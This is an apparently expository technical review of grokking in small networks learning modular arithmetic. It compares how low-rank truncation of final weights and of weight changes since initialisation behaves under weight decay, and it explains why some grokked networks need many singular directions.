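DeMoss and colleagues combined low-rank truncation and rounding with bzip2 to compress small transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds for each operation. This compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than bzip2 alone. The compressed file grew while a network memorised and shrank as it generalised. Without regularisation, the file stayed large and the networks never generalised. Rounding without truncation gave files about twice as large, and for addition and subtraction it did not show the rise and fall in size in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. Some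 of the simplification is therefore visible only in the singular directions.

These results support compressibility less strongly than the ratio of 30 to 40 might suggest. The main results allow compression to change the training loss by up to 1. An average loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the right answer, so the compressed network may give right answers a much lower probability than the original does, and the procedure doesn't check its test accuracy. The pattern held when DeMoss and colleagues varied the tolerance, but the most compressible networks were trained with an extra penalty on the entropy of the singular values, which partly accounts for their low rank. Even these networks were too complex for a mathematical guarantee of generalisation. By the formula that DeMoss and colleagues use, an addition network trained on about 2,550 pairs would have to fit into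 less than a kilobyte to get such a guarantee.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, saw a similar fall in complexity in a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each weight with one of four symbols according to its rank within its layer, so shrinking all the weights equally would not change the symbols. The estimated complexity of the simplest program that could produce the resulting patterns fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. At the end of training, bypassing the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy, while bypassing those in early or late layers ruined it. This suggests a lot of redundancy, though the network started with far more layers than modular arithmetic needs.

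### Truncating a grokked transformer one matrix at a time

None of these measurements shows how many directions a grokked network needs. Mehendale and Chopra counted them in a simpler network than Xu's, with one layer, one task and no LayerNorm. They trained it on 2,822 pairs for 25,000 steps with λ = 1, and 14 of the first 15 runs grokked. After settling on a way to measure when compression happens, they trained another 15 runs to test it. All 15 grokked, bringing the total to 29 of 30.

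They truncated the final weights of one matrix and left the rest of the network unchanged, then repeated this for the other matrices. The accuracy count is the smallest number of top directions that keeps 99% of the test accuracy. They also computed an output count, because accuracy can stay high while the scores behind it change a good deal. It is the smallest k for which

‖f(k) − f‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖f‖.

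Here f contains the scores for all the test pairs, f(k) contains the scores after truncation to rank k, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The average score for each pair is subtracted first, which doesn't change the answer probabilities.

For comparison, they kept the same number of the smallest directions, or a random subspace of the same dimension. The table gives averages over the 14 grokked networks from the first set.

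| Matrix | Accuracy count | Accuracy with the top directions | With the smallest directions | With a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 7.7 of 97 | 99.74% | 1.01% | 1.31% |
| MLP input | 13.0 of 128 | 99.80% | 5.50% | 12.49% |
| MLP output | 8.7 of 128 | 99.95% | 5.50% | 8.00% |
| Unembedding | 8.8 of 98 | 99.86% | 1.07% | 6.02% |

The comparisons show that the network depends on the directions with the largest singular values, rather than on just any handful. The two figures of 5.50% are identical because keeping only the smallest directions of either MLP matrix effectively switches the MLP off.

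The embedding's count of 7.7 is close to the eight directions predicted for four frequencies. The attention output matrix needs 12.8 of 128 directions, and the activity of the 512 neurons can be confined to about 17 directions. At the end of training, the output counts for the four matrices in the table lie between 8.1 and 13.0, so the network's comfortable margin alone does not explain the low accuracy counts.

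The possible savings are large, since thirteen pieces of the MLP input matrix take about an eighth of the storage of the full matrix. Xu's networks failed with 64 pieces, about five times as many. However, Mehendale and Chopra truncated only one matrix at a time. If each truncation changes the outputs by up to 10%, truncating all the matrices together could change them by much more, and these counts don't show whether the network would still work.

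### The narrowing during the transition

Mehendale and Chopra then repeated every run, saving the weights every 250 steps, and aligned the runs at their onsets. The next table shows how the output counts changed on average across the 29 grokked networks.

| Steps from onset | Test accuracy | Output count, MLP input | Range over the four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 15.7% | 28.0 | 27–53 |
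| −500 | 82.4% | 18.3 | 17–24 |
| 0 | 96.9% | 15.9 | 11–17 |
| +3,000 | 100.0% | 13.8 | 9–14 |

By the end of training, the range was 8–13. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization. (It did not occur during the transition in the simpler networks without attention that they also trained.)

The narrowing coincides with the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described. The restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before the onset, so the wave solution was already taking shape. The excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before the onset, as the memorised answers disappeared. The output counts of the two MLP matrices and the unembedding were halfway down about 740 to 960 steps before the onset. Only the embedding narrowed later, at about the onset.

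Seven other runs fitted all their training pairs but did not grok within 25,000 steps. One had the same weight decay as the main runs, and the other six had weaker decay. Their output counts at the end of training were much higher.

| Runs | Embedding | MLP input | MLP output | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 grokked, λ = 1, 3,000 steps after onset | 8.6 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| One that never grokked, λ = 1 | 23 | 26 | 49 | 55 |
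| Three that never grokked, λ = 0.3 | 29–30 | 30–31 | 48–52 | 53–59 |
| Three that never grokked, λ = 0.1 | 35–38 | 35–37 | 67–69 | 78–83 |

"Never" is too strong for some of these, since Xu's two-task networks did grok at λ = 0.1, but only long after step 25,000. The comparison also mixes the effects of grokking and weight decay in all but one of the seven runs.

Some runs with λ = 1 grokked much earlier than others, which allows a better comparison. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions of the MLP input matrix hold 99% of its energy. At step 5,000, before any network had generalised, the count averaged 73.5 for the networks that would later grok and was 75 for the one that would not. By step 15,000, it averaged 22.4 for the 21 networks that had grokked and 67.2 for the eight that were still to grok, and was 81 for the one that never did. All the networks had trained for the same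 number of steps with the same weight decay, so time under weight decay can't explain the difference.

The embedding's energy, by contrast, is spread over almost as many directions in the grokked networks as in those that never grokked. At the end of training, 99% of it takes up 30 directions in the grokked networks and 34 to 44 in the others. Yet about eight directions are enough for the grokked embedding to work. Most of the small singular values contribute almost nothing to the answers here, although Truong's warning that they may still be necessary is reasonable in general.

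Low rank also occurs without grokking. The query matrices, which help determine how much attention each head pays to each input symbol, had rank 4 in all seven runs that never grokked, as in the grokked runs. The network outputs its answer at the equals sign, which is the same in every example, so each of the four heads needs only one query.

### Does low rank cause grokking?

If a network generalises because its matrices lose rank, the fall in rank should come before generalisation. To test this, Mehendale and Chopra had to separate two falls in the effective rank of the MLP input matrix. The early fall happens whether or not a network groks. It occurs as the random initial weights fade, and it lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value by step 4,000.

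After a plateau, the effective rank of the grokking networks dropped again, by 60% between step 4,000 and the end of training. In the seven runs that never grokked, it fell by 15–23% over the same period. On average, the later drop was steepest 905 steps after the onset, and it came after the onset in 27 of the 29 networks. In the 15 runs reserved for testing this measure, the average lag was 850 steps.

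The drop followed the onset of grokking, whether that came early or late. Every network had fitted its training pairs by step 250, but the onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Across the runs, the correlation between the timing of the onset and the timing of the steepest part of the drop was 0.99, so the drop can't simply be a delayed effect of memorising.

Compression began before grokking was complete. Effective rank started to fall about 1,900 steps before the onset, which is the point at which test accuracy reaches 95%, near the end of the transition. Test accuracy averaged 34% when the drop began, and 37% of the drop took place before the onset. But in 28 of the 29 networks, the drop did not begin until test accuracy had reached 10%, so the networks had usually started to generalise before their matrices began to compress.

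For the MLP input matrix, the output count had fallen halfway about 860 steps before the onset and roughly 1,800 steps before the effective rank fell fastest. Weight decay may account for much of the 1,800-step gap. Once a direction no longer affects the outputs, the training loss does little to maintain it, but with λ = 1 its weights still take about 700 steps to halve, and about 17% of their size remains after 1,800 steps. The network would therefore stop using a direction well before it disappears from the matrix. This would also explain why a network measured at its onset can look less compact than its solution is.

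Yunis suggests a more causal reading, in which a network first memorises and weight decay then pushes it to generalise by favouring low-rank weights. The timing doesn't rule this out entirely, because a low-rank solution could develop alongside high-rank memorised material without lowering the effective rank of the whole matrix. But Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of some matrices from the start of training, and this did not make grokking happen earlier. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

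*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) reports the opposite effect from a different intervention. Adding a penalty that pushes the weights towards low rank sped up grokking, particularly with little training data. The paper's stated limitations include the need for results from more seeds and the lack of an established causal link between the fall in rank and generalisation.

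*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) provides some evidence on timing from outside arithmetic. It covers Dyck, a task about matching brackets, and SCAN, which turns simple commands into sequences of actions. In one Dyck network, the three largest singular values of the query matrix started almost equal, at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000, the largest was 1.24 and the next was below 0.001, so the matrix had almost exactly rank one. The compression was milder on SCAN. On both tasks, the gap between the two largest singular values was still small when the network grokked and kept growing long afterwards. Query matrices can have low rank without grokking, so the low rank is weak evidence for a compact solution, but the order of events is the same as in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers.

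## Truncating the weights or their change since initialisation

Mehendale and Chopra's transformers keep their accuracy with 8 to 13 directions per matrix, while Xu's networks lose much or nearly all of theirs at 64. But Xu truncates the weight change since initialisation, ΔW, whereas Mehendale and Chopra truncate the final weights, W.

| | Xu | Mehendale and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix truncated | ΔW, final minus initial weights | W, the final weights |
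| Matrix in the shortened network | Initial weights plus truncated ΔW | Truncated W |
| Truncated at once | All 12 or 24 trunk matrices | One matrix |
| Left at final values | Embeddings and heads | All the other matrices |

Xu explicitly mentions adding the initial weights back only for trajectory reconstruction and uniform scaling. Truncation must also add them back, because keeping all 128 pieces of ΔW restores the original accuracy, and ΔW alone would not.

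Strong weight decay removes the initial weights from the network during training. If they stayed, the choice between W and ΔW would be fairly harmless, so their disappearance could account for much of the disagreement. This explanation is an inference from both sides' published settings. Neither side proposes it, and Mehendale and Chopra don't cite Xu's papers.

### What weight decay does to the initial weights

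*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), a study of how language models forget examples they have seen, works out what AdamW's final weights consist of. With a constant learning rate η, the weights after T steps are

W(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ · W(0) + L(T),

where the superscript T is a power. W(0) is the random initial matrix, and L(T) is the sum of all the updates that came from the gradient, each shrunk by the weight decay that followed it. We can call L(T) the learned part. Subtracting the initial matrix gives the weight change,

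ΔW = L(T) − [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ] · W(0).

Without weight decay, the square bracket is zero and ΔW is exactly the learned part. With λ = 1 and η = 0.001, the contribution of the initial weights shrinks to about two millionths of its original size after 13,000 steps, which is roughly when Xu's two-task networks grok at this setting. The final matrix is then almost entirely the learned part, while ΔW is the learned part minus the random initial matrix.

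The same happens at weaker weight decay, because those networks take longer to grok. The table uses the average number of steps Xu's two-task networks needed to grok addition.

| Weight decay | Steps to grok addition | Initial weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 0.0002% |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 0.006% |

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, the large network at λ = 1 grokked fastest, after 6,400 steps, when 0.17% of its initial weights remained.

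Another way to see this is to treat the weights as a moving average of recent updates, as *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) does. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, a timescale that *Straight to Zero* (2025) uses to explain how learning rates should fall during language model training. This timescale is 1,000 steps at λ = 1 and 10,000 at λ = 0.1. The two-task networks all trained for eight to thirteen timescales before they grokked.

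This removes only the direct contribution of the initial weights. They also influenced the early gradients, and through them the rest of training, so the learned part may still reflect patterns from the initial matrix. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* raises the same caveat about early training examples.

ΔW is still worth studying when weight decay removes little of the starting weights. When someone fine-tunes a language model for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay removes only about 1% of them, so the change is almost purely what the model learned. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* finds that a noticeable share of the initialisation survives even when a language model with 124 million weights is trained from scratch. Xu's warning that LoRA may fail on grokked networks is doubtful, because LoRA normally starts from trained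 weights that should stay, while the weight change in Xu's networks also had to erase a random matrix.

### What truncation leaves behind

Adding the initial weights to a truncated ΔW gives the final matrix minus the components that truncation discarded. If ΔW contains the negative of the whole initial matrix, some of the discarded components cancelled parts of that matrix, so removing them leaves some of the random initial weights in the result.

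Suppose a weight matrix starts with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and training reduces it to zero because the network doesn't use it. Truncating the final matrix to any rank does no harm, since it is already zero. But ΔW is minus the initial matrix, so it has rank two. Truncating ΔW to rank one cancels only the larger of the initial matrix's two singular components, which leaves the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead of zero. Truncating ΔW would therefore make an unused matrix appear to need its full rank.

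For larger matrices, random-matrix theory gives the size of the remainder, measured as the square root of its energy. A random matrix has no small group of dominant directions, so its smaller pieces add up to a substantial amount. The next table shows how much of a random matrix remains after cancelling its largest pieces, assuming that the learned part takes up few of the pieces that truncation keeps.

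| Pieces cancelled, out of 128 | Size remaining, 128 × 128 matrix | Size remaining, 256 × 128 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 33% | 46% |
| 80 | 21% | 35% |
| 100 | 9% | 22% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% |

Xu's small and medium networks appear to contain both shapes, since the reported number of weights fits four square attention matrices and two 256 × 128 feed-forward matrices in each layer. At rank 64, the truncated trunk therefore still contains a third to a half of its original random weights, which training had removed. By rank 80 to 100, where Xu says accuracy starts to recover, the remaining share is much smaller.

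Mehendale and Chopra's results show that a small random remainder can greatly increase a count of directions. In three of their runs with λ = 0.1, about 8% of the initial weights remained after 25,000 steps, and the key matrices, which work with the query matrices to direct attention, needed 18 or 19 directions to hold 99% of their energy. In the runs with λ = 0.3, almost none of the initial weights remained, and the key matrices needed only four. None of these networks had grokked, so grokking can't explain the difference. The query matrices needed only four directions even at λ = 0.1, perhaps because their learned part was larger. Truncating ΔW to rank 64 leaves at least four times as much random material as the λ = 0.1 runs had.

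The remainder could also ruin the answers if it is large enough relative to the learned weights. Mehendale and Chopra tested how well a simpler grokked network, without attention, tolerates noise. They added random numbers to both of its weight matrices and measured the noise relative to the spread of the weights in each matrix. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71% with noise at 30% of that spread, to 14% at 60% and to 5% at 90%. If the final weights in Xu's trunks are about as large as the initial ones, a remainder of 33–46% is within the range that caused this damage. The comparison is between very different networks and rests on a single seed, but it shows that a remainder of this size could do serious harm.

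### Comparing the weight change with a random matrix

If ΔW consists mostly of the initial matrix, its energy should be distributed roughly as in a random matrix. In Xu's averages, 44–52% of the directions capture 90% of the energy and 77–80% capture 99%, close to the 51% and 77% for a square random matrix.

The agreement is less exact than it appears from these figures, because a third of the trunk matrices aren't square. The singular values of a random 256 × 128 matrix are closer to equal than those of a random square matrix, so it takes about 66% of the directions to capture 90% of the energy and 93% to capture 99%. Averaged over four square matrices and two of these, the figures for a purely random trunk would be about 56% and 82%. Xu's weight changes are somewhat more concentrated than that, as one would expect from a random matrix combined with a modest learned part in a few large directions.

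Xu also reports a spectral entropy of about 0.87 in all 15 conditions. If this is the entropy of the energy shares divided by its maximum, a random 128 × 128 matrix would have about 0.90 and a random 256 × 128 matrix about 0.95. By this measure too, Xu's matrices are close to random but slightly more concentrated.

Xu writes that the top 50 pieces capture about 88% of the energy, which doesn't fit with random matrices, where the top 50 capture about 80% if the matrix is square and less if it is rectangular. The 88% is also hard to reconcile with Xu's own table, which implies about 90% at 64 pieces and 99% at about 102. Pieces 51 to 64 would then hold 2% of the energy, or about 0.14% each, and pieces 65 to 102 would hold 9%, or about 0.24% each. But the pieces are in order of size, so within a single matrix the later ones can't be larger. The figure may belong to rank 64, since a random square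 matrix has 89% of its energy in its top 64 pieces.

The energy figures have two possible explanations. Either the random initial matrix dominates ΔW, or the learned weights in Xu's trunks are themselves spread over nearly all directions, much like a random matrix. Evidence from a similar task favours the first explanation. In Mehendale and Chopra's grokked transformers, the MLP input matrix had 99% of its energy in 18 of 128 directions at the end of training. But those transformers were simpler and trained for thousands of steps after they grokked, so Xu's trunks could be different.

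### Does this explain the effect of weight decay?

Xu's networks become much harder to truncate as weight decay increases. The disappearance of the initial weights doesn't explain this, because they disappear almost completely in all 15 conditions. Truncation therefore brings back about the same amount of the random initial weights at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.

The size of the learned weights is a better candidate. Stronger weight decay makes them smaller, so the same remainder is a relatively larger disturbance. In Mehendale and Chopra's network without attention, the size of the first weight matrix after training was 1,252 without weight decay and 748 at λ = 0.1. LayerNorm may add to the effect in Xu's transformers. It rescales the numbers that enter each layer, so the weights can shrink a good deal without changing the answers, and a random matrix of fixed size then has a larger relative effect.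 Truncation is also more likely to discard small learned weights, because it keeps only the largest pieces of ΔW. If the initial matrix is the larger of the two parts, most of the pieces kept come from it.

Xu's explanation is that strong decay moves the important information into the small singular values. This would be surprising, because Yunis found that stronger weight decay further reduced the rank of the final weights, and that networks trained with very strong decay still generalised at much lower rank. If Xu's trunks behave similarly, the rank of their final weights falls as λ rises, while their weight changes since initialisation become harder to truncate. Subtracting the initial weights could cause this difference. However, Yunis's networks were different from Xu's and had not grokked.

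The effect of network size is harder to explain. Truncating a square random matrix to rank 64 gives an error of about 61% at the size of Xu's large network, compared with 33% at the size of the small one. On the simplest version of this account, the large network should therefore lose more accuracy, but at the three lowest weight decays it lost less. This may be because its learned weights are larger relative to its initial ones under weak decay. The energy figures suggest this, since the large network needed 44%, 47% and 49% of its directions for 90% of the energy at these settings, the lowest values in the table. But Xu doesn't report the sizes of the initial and final weights, so this remains a guess.

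### One matrix at a time or all at once

The protocols also differ in how many matrices they truncate together. Xu writes in the introduction to *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* that truncating "even a single weight matrix destroys performance". The experiments don't show this, because they truncate all the trunk matrices together, to the same rank. Mehendale and Chopra truncated single matrices and found the opposite in their networks.

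Truncating several matrices adds up their errors. Suppose each truncation alone changes the outputs by 10%, the limit in Mehendale and Chopra's output count. If the changes are small and unrelated, their squares add, so four truncations change the outputs by about 20% and twelve by about 35%. If the changes are all in the same direction, the totals are 40% and 120%.

There is some reason to expect the milder outcome. A transformer's layers pass information through a shared list of numbers (128 here), to which each layer adds its result. Mehendale and Chopra compared the directions in which one part of the network writes to this list with those from which the next part reads. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.25, the match was 0.92 between what attention writes and what the MLP reads, and 0.89 between the MLP's output and the unembedding. Truncating two such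 neighbours would discard much of the same material, so the second cut would add little damage. Attention and the MLP matched about as closely in networks that never grokked, so this is probably a property of trained transformers in general.

Joint truncation of the final weights has also worked in Yunis's four larger networks and, with a looser limit on the damage, in the grokked transformers of DeMoss and colleagues. Truncating many matrices at once may worsen Xu's results, but it seems unlikely to explain accuracies of 3% to 8% at half or a quarter of the full rank.

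### Why a few trajectory directions succeed

Trajectory reconstruction also starts from the initial weights and has to cancel them, yet it needs only a few directions, possibly because each direction covers the weights of the whole network.

A checkpoint's displacement from initialisation is its learned part minus the portion of the initial weights that has decayed. At λ = 1, more than 99% of the initial weights are gone after 5,000 steps, so the displacement of nearly every later checkpoint includes the same vector, the negative of the initial weights. This vector is a single direction in the space of all the weights, and moving far enough along it cancels the initial weights in every matrix at once. Cancelling them one matrix at a time takes all 128 rank-one components of each of the 12 matrices in the small trunk, or 1,536 components in total.

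A direction that almost every checkpoint shares will be prominent in the SVD of the path, especially since Xu chose to preserve the dominant drift by not subtracting the average checkpoint first. According to Xu, subtracting the average gave similar counts of directions, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the earliest checkpoints still differ from the later ones along the same line. If this explanation is right, Xu's contrast between a few global directions and full-rank matrices is real, but it describes the removal of the initial weights at least as much as the encoding of an algorithm.

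The leading direction must also contain part of the learned solution, though, as one would expect if it points roughly towards the average of the later checkpoints. If it consisted only of the initial weights, moving along it would leave a network with almost no weights, which could only guess. Always giving the most common answer would score about 2% at best. In the detailed results for seed 42, the three-task networks with one direction answered between 9.5% and 58.7% of the questions correctly, depending on the task and the weight decay, and the two-task networks between 3.5% and 11.5%. These results contradict Xu's statement that the first direction "carries no generalization capability".

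### Low-dimensional paths and random walks

A path through a high-dimensional space can look simple even if nothing guides it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for a long random walk, in which each step is independent of the last. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD of the path after subtracting its average. The share of the variance along the k-th direction is

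6 / (π²k²),

or about 61% for the first direction and 15% for the second. The first 12 directions together account for about 95%. If one doesn't subtract the average, as in Xu's calculation, the same kind of walk has 81% in its first direction and 96% in its first five. For Xu's three-task networks at seed 42, the corresponding figures are 90–94% and about 99%. The differences from an unguided walk are real but smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

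A random walk under weight decay is a fairer comparison. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk that is constantly pulled back towards a central point, as weight decay does to the weights. In many dimensions, this walk stays at a roughly fixed distance from the centre and keeps turning into new directions. By their formula, a walk of 13,000 steps with Xu's learning rate and λ = 1 would have only about 15% of its variance in the first direction, measured around its average.

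So a random walk without drift can't explain why Xu's paths are so simple. Something must move most of the checkpoints in the same direction from the starting point. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a random walk with a steady drift, the first direction picks out the drift. In Xu's networks, the drift could come from the network building and maintaining a solution, from the decay of the initial weights, or from both. One could tell these apart by measuring how closely the first direction lines up with the initial weights.

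### Counting what a reconstruction has to store

Xu plots accuracy against the number of parameters each method uses, and trajectory reconstruction appears to need far fewer than truncation. This is because the count includes little more than the coefficients of the directions and omits the directions themselves, which take more storage than the network.

Directions that don't depend on training can take almost no space to store. Mehendale and Chopra mention 2018 work by Li and colleagues, who trained networks inside low-dimensional random subspaces of the weights. A computer can regenerate random directions from the seed that produced them, so a network trained this way can be stored as the seed and its coordinates in the subspace. If a thousand directions are enough, the network can be stored in about a thousand numbers, however many weights it has.

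Xu cites Li and colleagues' work as the framework for trajectory reconstruction, but extracts the directions from a network that has already learned the task. These directions carry most of the information, and the coefficients only determine how they are combined. Random directions can't replace them afterwards, because five would capture almost nothing of a displacement with 315,427 entries. Li and colleagues' approach works only if training stays inside the random subspace from the start.

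By contrast, low-rank truncation of W needs only the final network. If each of the small trunk's 12 matrices could be cut to rank 13, the figure for the MLP input matrix in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, storing them would take about 47,000 numbers instead of 262,000. Neither side of the dispute reports whether Xu's trunks would still work after this truncation.

### What Xu could reply

Xu's comparison of truncation with trajectory reconstruction is fair and describes ΔW correctly. Both methods start from the initial weights and try to rebuild the same weight change, but only reconstruction succeeds with few directions. The comparison supports Xu's broader claim about redundancy only if the learned part also has high rank.

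Xu has a better argument from the heads. They also start out random, and truncating their weight changes to rank 64 leaves about a quarter of a random matrix of the same shape. Yet Xu's networks kept their accuracy under this truncation, even at λ = 1. Random remainders are evidently not always harmful, so Xu could argue that the trunk fails for a different reason. The difference may instead arise because the trunk's remainder is larger and disturbs many matrices in sequence, while no later layer can amplify an error in a head. The heads' learned weights may also be larger. But these explanations add assumptions that the published figures don't test.

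Xu's trunks may also really need more directions than Mehendale and Chopra's, because they hold three algorithms and because Xu may have truncated them before weight decay had removed all the memorised material. The gradient could also have preserved useful parts of the initial matrix while weight decay erased the rest, which would make the final weights less simple than the decay formula suggests.

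### A test on the same checkpoints

Truncating W instead of ΔW in Xu's own networks would largely settle what causes the failures. The experiment would cut all the trunk matrices to rank 64 together, as Xu did, but use the truncated final matrices without adding the initial weights. If the remainder of the initial weights causes the failures, accuracy should stay close to the original at every weight decay, without the steep fall between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. If grokked trunks use their full rank, accuracy at λ = 1 should still drop below 10%. The networks have at most 2.2 million weights, so the experiment would take little compute.

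To test how much the random weights alone can lower accuracy, a control could leave W intact and add only the smaller half of the pieces of a fresh random matrix, drawn in the same way as the initial weights. If accuracy fell about as far as it did under truncation, there would be no need to assume that the learned solution has high rank. The same control would be relevant to Xu's pruning and scaling tests, since both change how much of the initial weights the network contains.

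The test is worth repeating at lower ranks, on single matrices, and on networks that continue training after they grok. With weight decay λ = 0.1, unused components of the weights take about 7,000 steps to halve, ten times as long as at λ = 1, so a network that has only just grokked may need more training to reach its simplest form. If the networks still worked with W truncated to rank 64 but failed at rank 30, the initial weights would explain Xu's failures at rank 64, and Xu's networks would still need more directions than Mehendale and Chopra's.

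## How many directions the solution uses, and how they are counted

Even if the initial weights cause Xu's failures at rank 64, they can't explain every grokked network that is hard to truncate. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network, without attention, whose final weights are close to full rank by their measure. It adds modulo 97 as reliably as their transformer, so grokking doesn't always lead to a compact solution.

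### A grokked network close to full rank

This network is an MLP with one hidden layer. Its input is a list of 194 numbers, all zero except for a 1 among the first 97, which marks a, and a 1 among the last 97, which marks b. A 128 × 194 matrix W₁ turns the list into one number for each of 128 hidden units. Each unit squares its number, and a second matrix turns the squares into 97 outputs. The training target is one-hot (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others), and the loss is the squared difference between the outputs and the target. Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 of these networks for 100,000 steps, and all 15 grokked at about step 12,600.

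Keeping the outputs within 10% requires 122 of the 128 directions of W₁ at step 20,000 and 127 at the end of training. About 13 were enough for the corresponding matrix in the transformer. An untrained MLP requires 116, and MLPs trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, require 123. By this measure, the grokked MLP is no more compact than one that memorises.

The solution uses many directions because it uses many frequencies. There are 48 frequencies modulo 97, and about 45 of them account for 99% of the energy in W₁. Each frequency can take up four directions here instead of two, because a and b enter through separate columns and each needs a cosine and a sine. All 48 frequencies would fill 192 directions, more than the 128 units can provide. There are fewer than three units per frequency on average, so almost every unit adds a new direction.

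### Why squared error calls for every frequency

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that solve modular addition in this kind of network, and found that training produces nearly the same weights.

1. Each hidden unit has one frequency ω and two phases, φ and ψ, which shift its waves. For the inputs a and b it receives cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ).
2. Squaring this gives a constant and four waves. One of them, cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ), depends only on the sum.
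3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrix multiplies the square by cos(ωc + φ + ψ). This produces the useful wave cos(ω(a + b − c)), at half strength, and several others whose phases vary from unit to unit.
4. Over many units, the useful waves add up and the others largely cancel.

If all 48 frequencies contribute equally, the useful waves and a constant add up to exactly the one-hot target. With s = a + b − c,

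(1/97) · [1 + 2cos(ω₁s) + 2cos(ω₂s) + … + 2cos(ω₄₈s)] = 1 if s is a multiple of 97, and 0 otherwise.

Each frequency supplies 2/97 of the target's energy, so dropping one from a network that matches its targets changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%. This is more than the output count allows. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the MLP's high count to this.

The four frequencies in the earlier example (1, 10, 22 and 35) are enough to answer every question correctly. But even with the best amplitudes, they and the constant reproduce only 9/97 of the target's energy, so the network would still have 91% of the squared error of one that outputs only zeros. When training on squared error, adding new frequencies therefore continues to reduce the loss long after the answers are right.

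Cross-entropy, the loss used for the transformers, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. It falls as the right answer's score rises above the others, and the wrong scores don't have to match particular values. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the MLP with cross-entropy, the output count was still about 120 just after grokking, but by the end of training it had fallen to 81 at one learning rate and 70 at another.

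### Cross-entropy does not always favour few frequencies

In theory, cross-entropy can also lead to a solution with every frequency. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of MLP under cross-entropy with a penalty on weight size. As the penalty approaches zero, the best solution approaches one with the largest margin for weights of a given size. They proved that for addition modulo p, in a network with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency in each unit and includes every frequency in at least one unit. The phases must also satisfy the condition in Gromov's formula, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) explains.

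The waves show why more frequencies give a larger margin. Suppose their amplitudes must add up to 4. The earlier example, with four frequencies of amplitude 1, has a margin of 1.28. If all 48 frequencies have an amplitude of 1/12 instead, the right answer still scores 4, but every wrong answer scores −0.04, so the margin is 4.04. No other division of the total gives a larger margin, because the wrong scores always average −0.04 and the highest of them can't be below their average.

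The theorem doesn't describe the trained networks very closely. For modulus 97, it requires 384 hidden units, three times as many as Mehendale and Chopra used. It also measures a network's size by summing the cubes of its units' sizes, while ordinary weight decay penalises squares. A unit's contribution to the output grows with the cube of its weights, so the sum of cubes stays the same however a given total amplitude is divided among units. The sum of squares is larger for many small units than for a few large ones with the same total amplitude. Ordinary weight decay therefore somewhat favours using fewer frequencies, even though more would widen the margin.

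### The effect of architecture and weight decay

Cross-entropy explains only part of the difference between the MLP and the transformer. When both are trained with it, the MLP still needs 70 to 81 directions after training. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the rest of the difference to architecture. The transformer uses one embedding for both numbers, so each frequency needs only two directions. Attention also confines the inputs to the transformer's MLP block to a few directions. This explanation is plausible, but the networks also differ in learning rate and length of training.

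To test whether weight decay was responsible, Mehendale and Chopra raised it in the cross-entropy MLP until the weights shrank as fast per step as the transformer's. The MLP grokked sooner, at step 2,300 instead of 10,100, but ended less compact. Xu's experiments cover the same range of shrinkage, so we can compare the two trends.

| Shrinkage per step | MLP, output count | MLP, accuracy count | Xu's accuracy at rank 64, mean of three sizes |
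|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70 of 128 | 48 of 128 | 76% |
| 0.03% | 100 of 128 | 62 of 128 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 118 of 128 | 70 of 128 | 5% |

This is evidence for Xu's claim. The MLP counts come from the final weights, so the initial weights can't have produced the trend, which is the opposite of what Yunis found in larger networks. Stronger decay may therefore make Xu's trained weights harder to truncate, even if truncating the weight change causes other problems. But the counts don't seem to explain the size of the effect, since an MLP that needs 70 directions to keep 99% of its accuracy would probably not drop to 5% with 64.

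The task also needs fewer directions than a high count suggests. In another experiment with squared error, Mehendale and Chopra replaced W₁ with the product of two narrower matrices, which limits its rank from the start of training. With a limit of 48 directions, all three networks reached 100% accuracy. With 32, they averaged 99.5%, but with 16, accuracy was only 55%. Thirty-two directions are a quarter of the number an unrestricted network uses, and they can hold eight frequencies at four directions each. At that limit, the two narrow matrices together contain 10,304 numbers instead of 24,832.

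The transformer's embedding ends up needing about 8 directions, but when Mehendale and Chopra limited it to 16 from the start, none of five runs grokked within 25,000 steps. All five grokked when the embedding was a product of two matrices without this limit. The number of directions in a finished solution is therefore a poor guide to how many a network needs while it is learning.

### Accuracy count and output count

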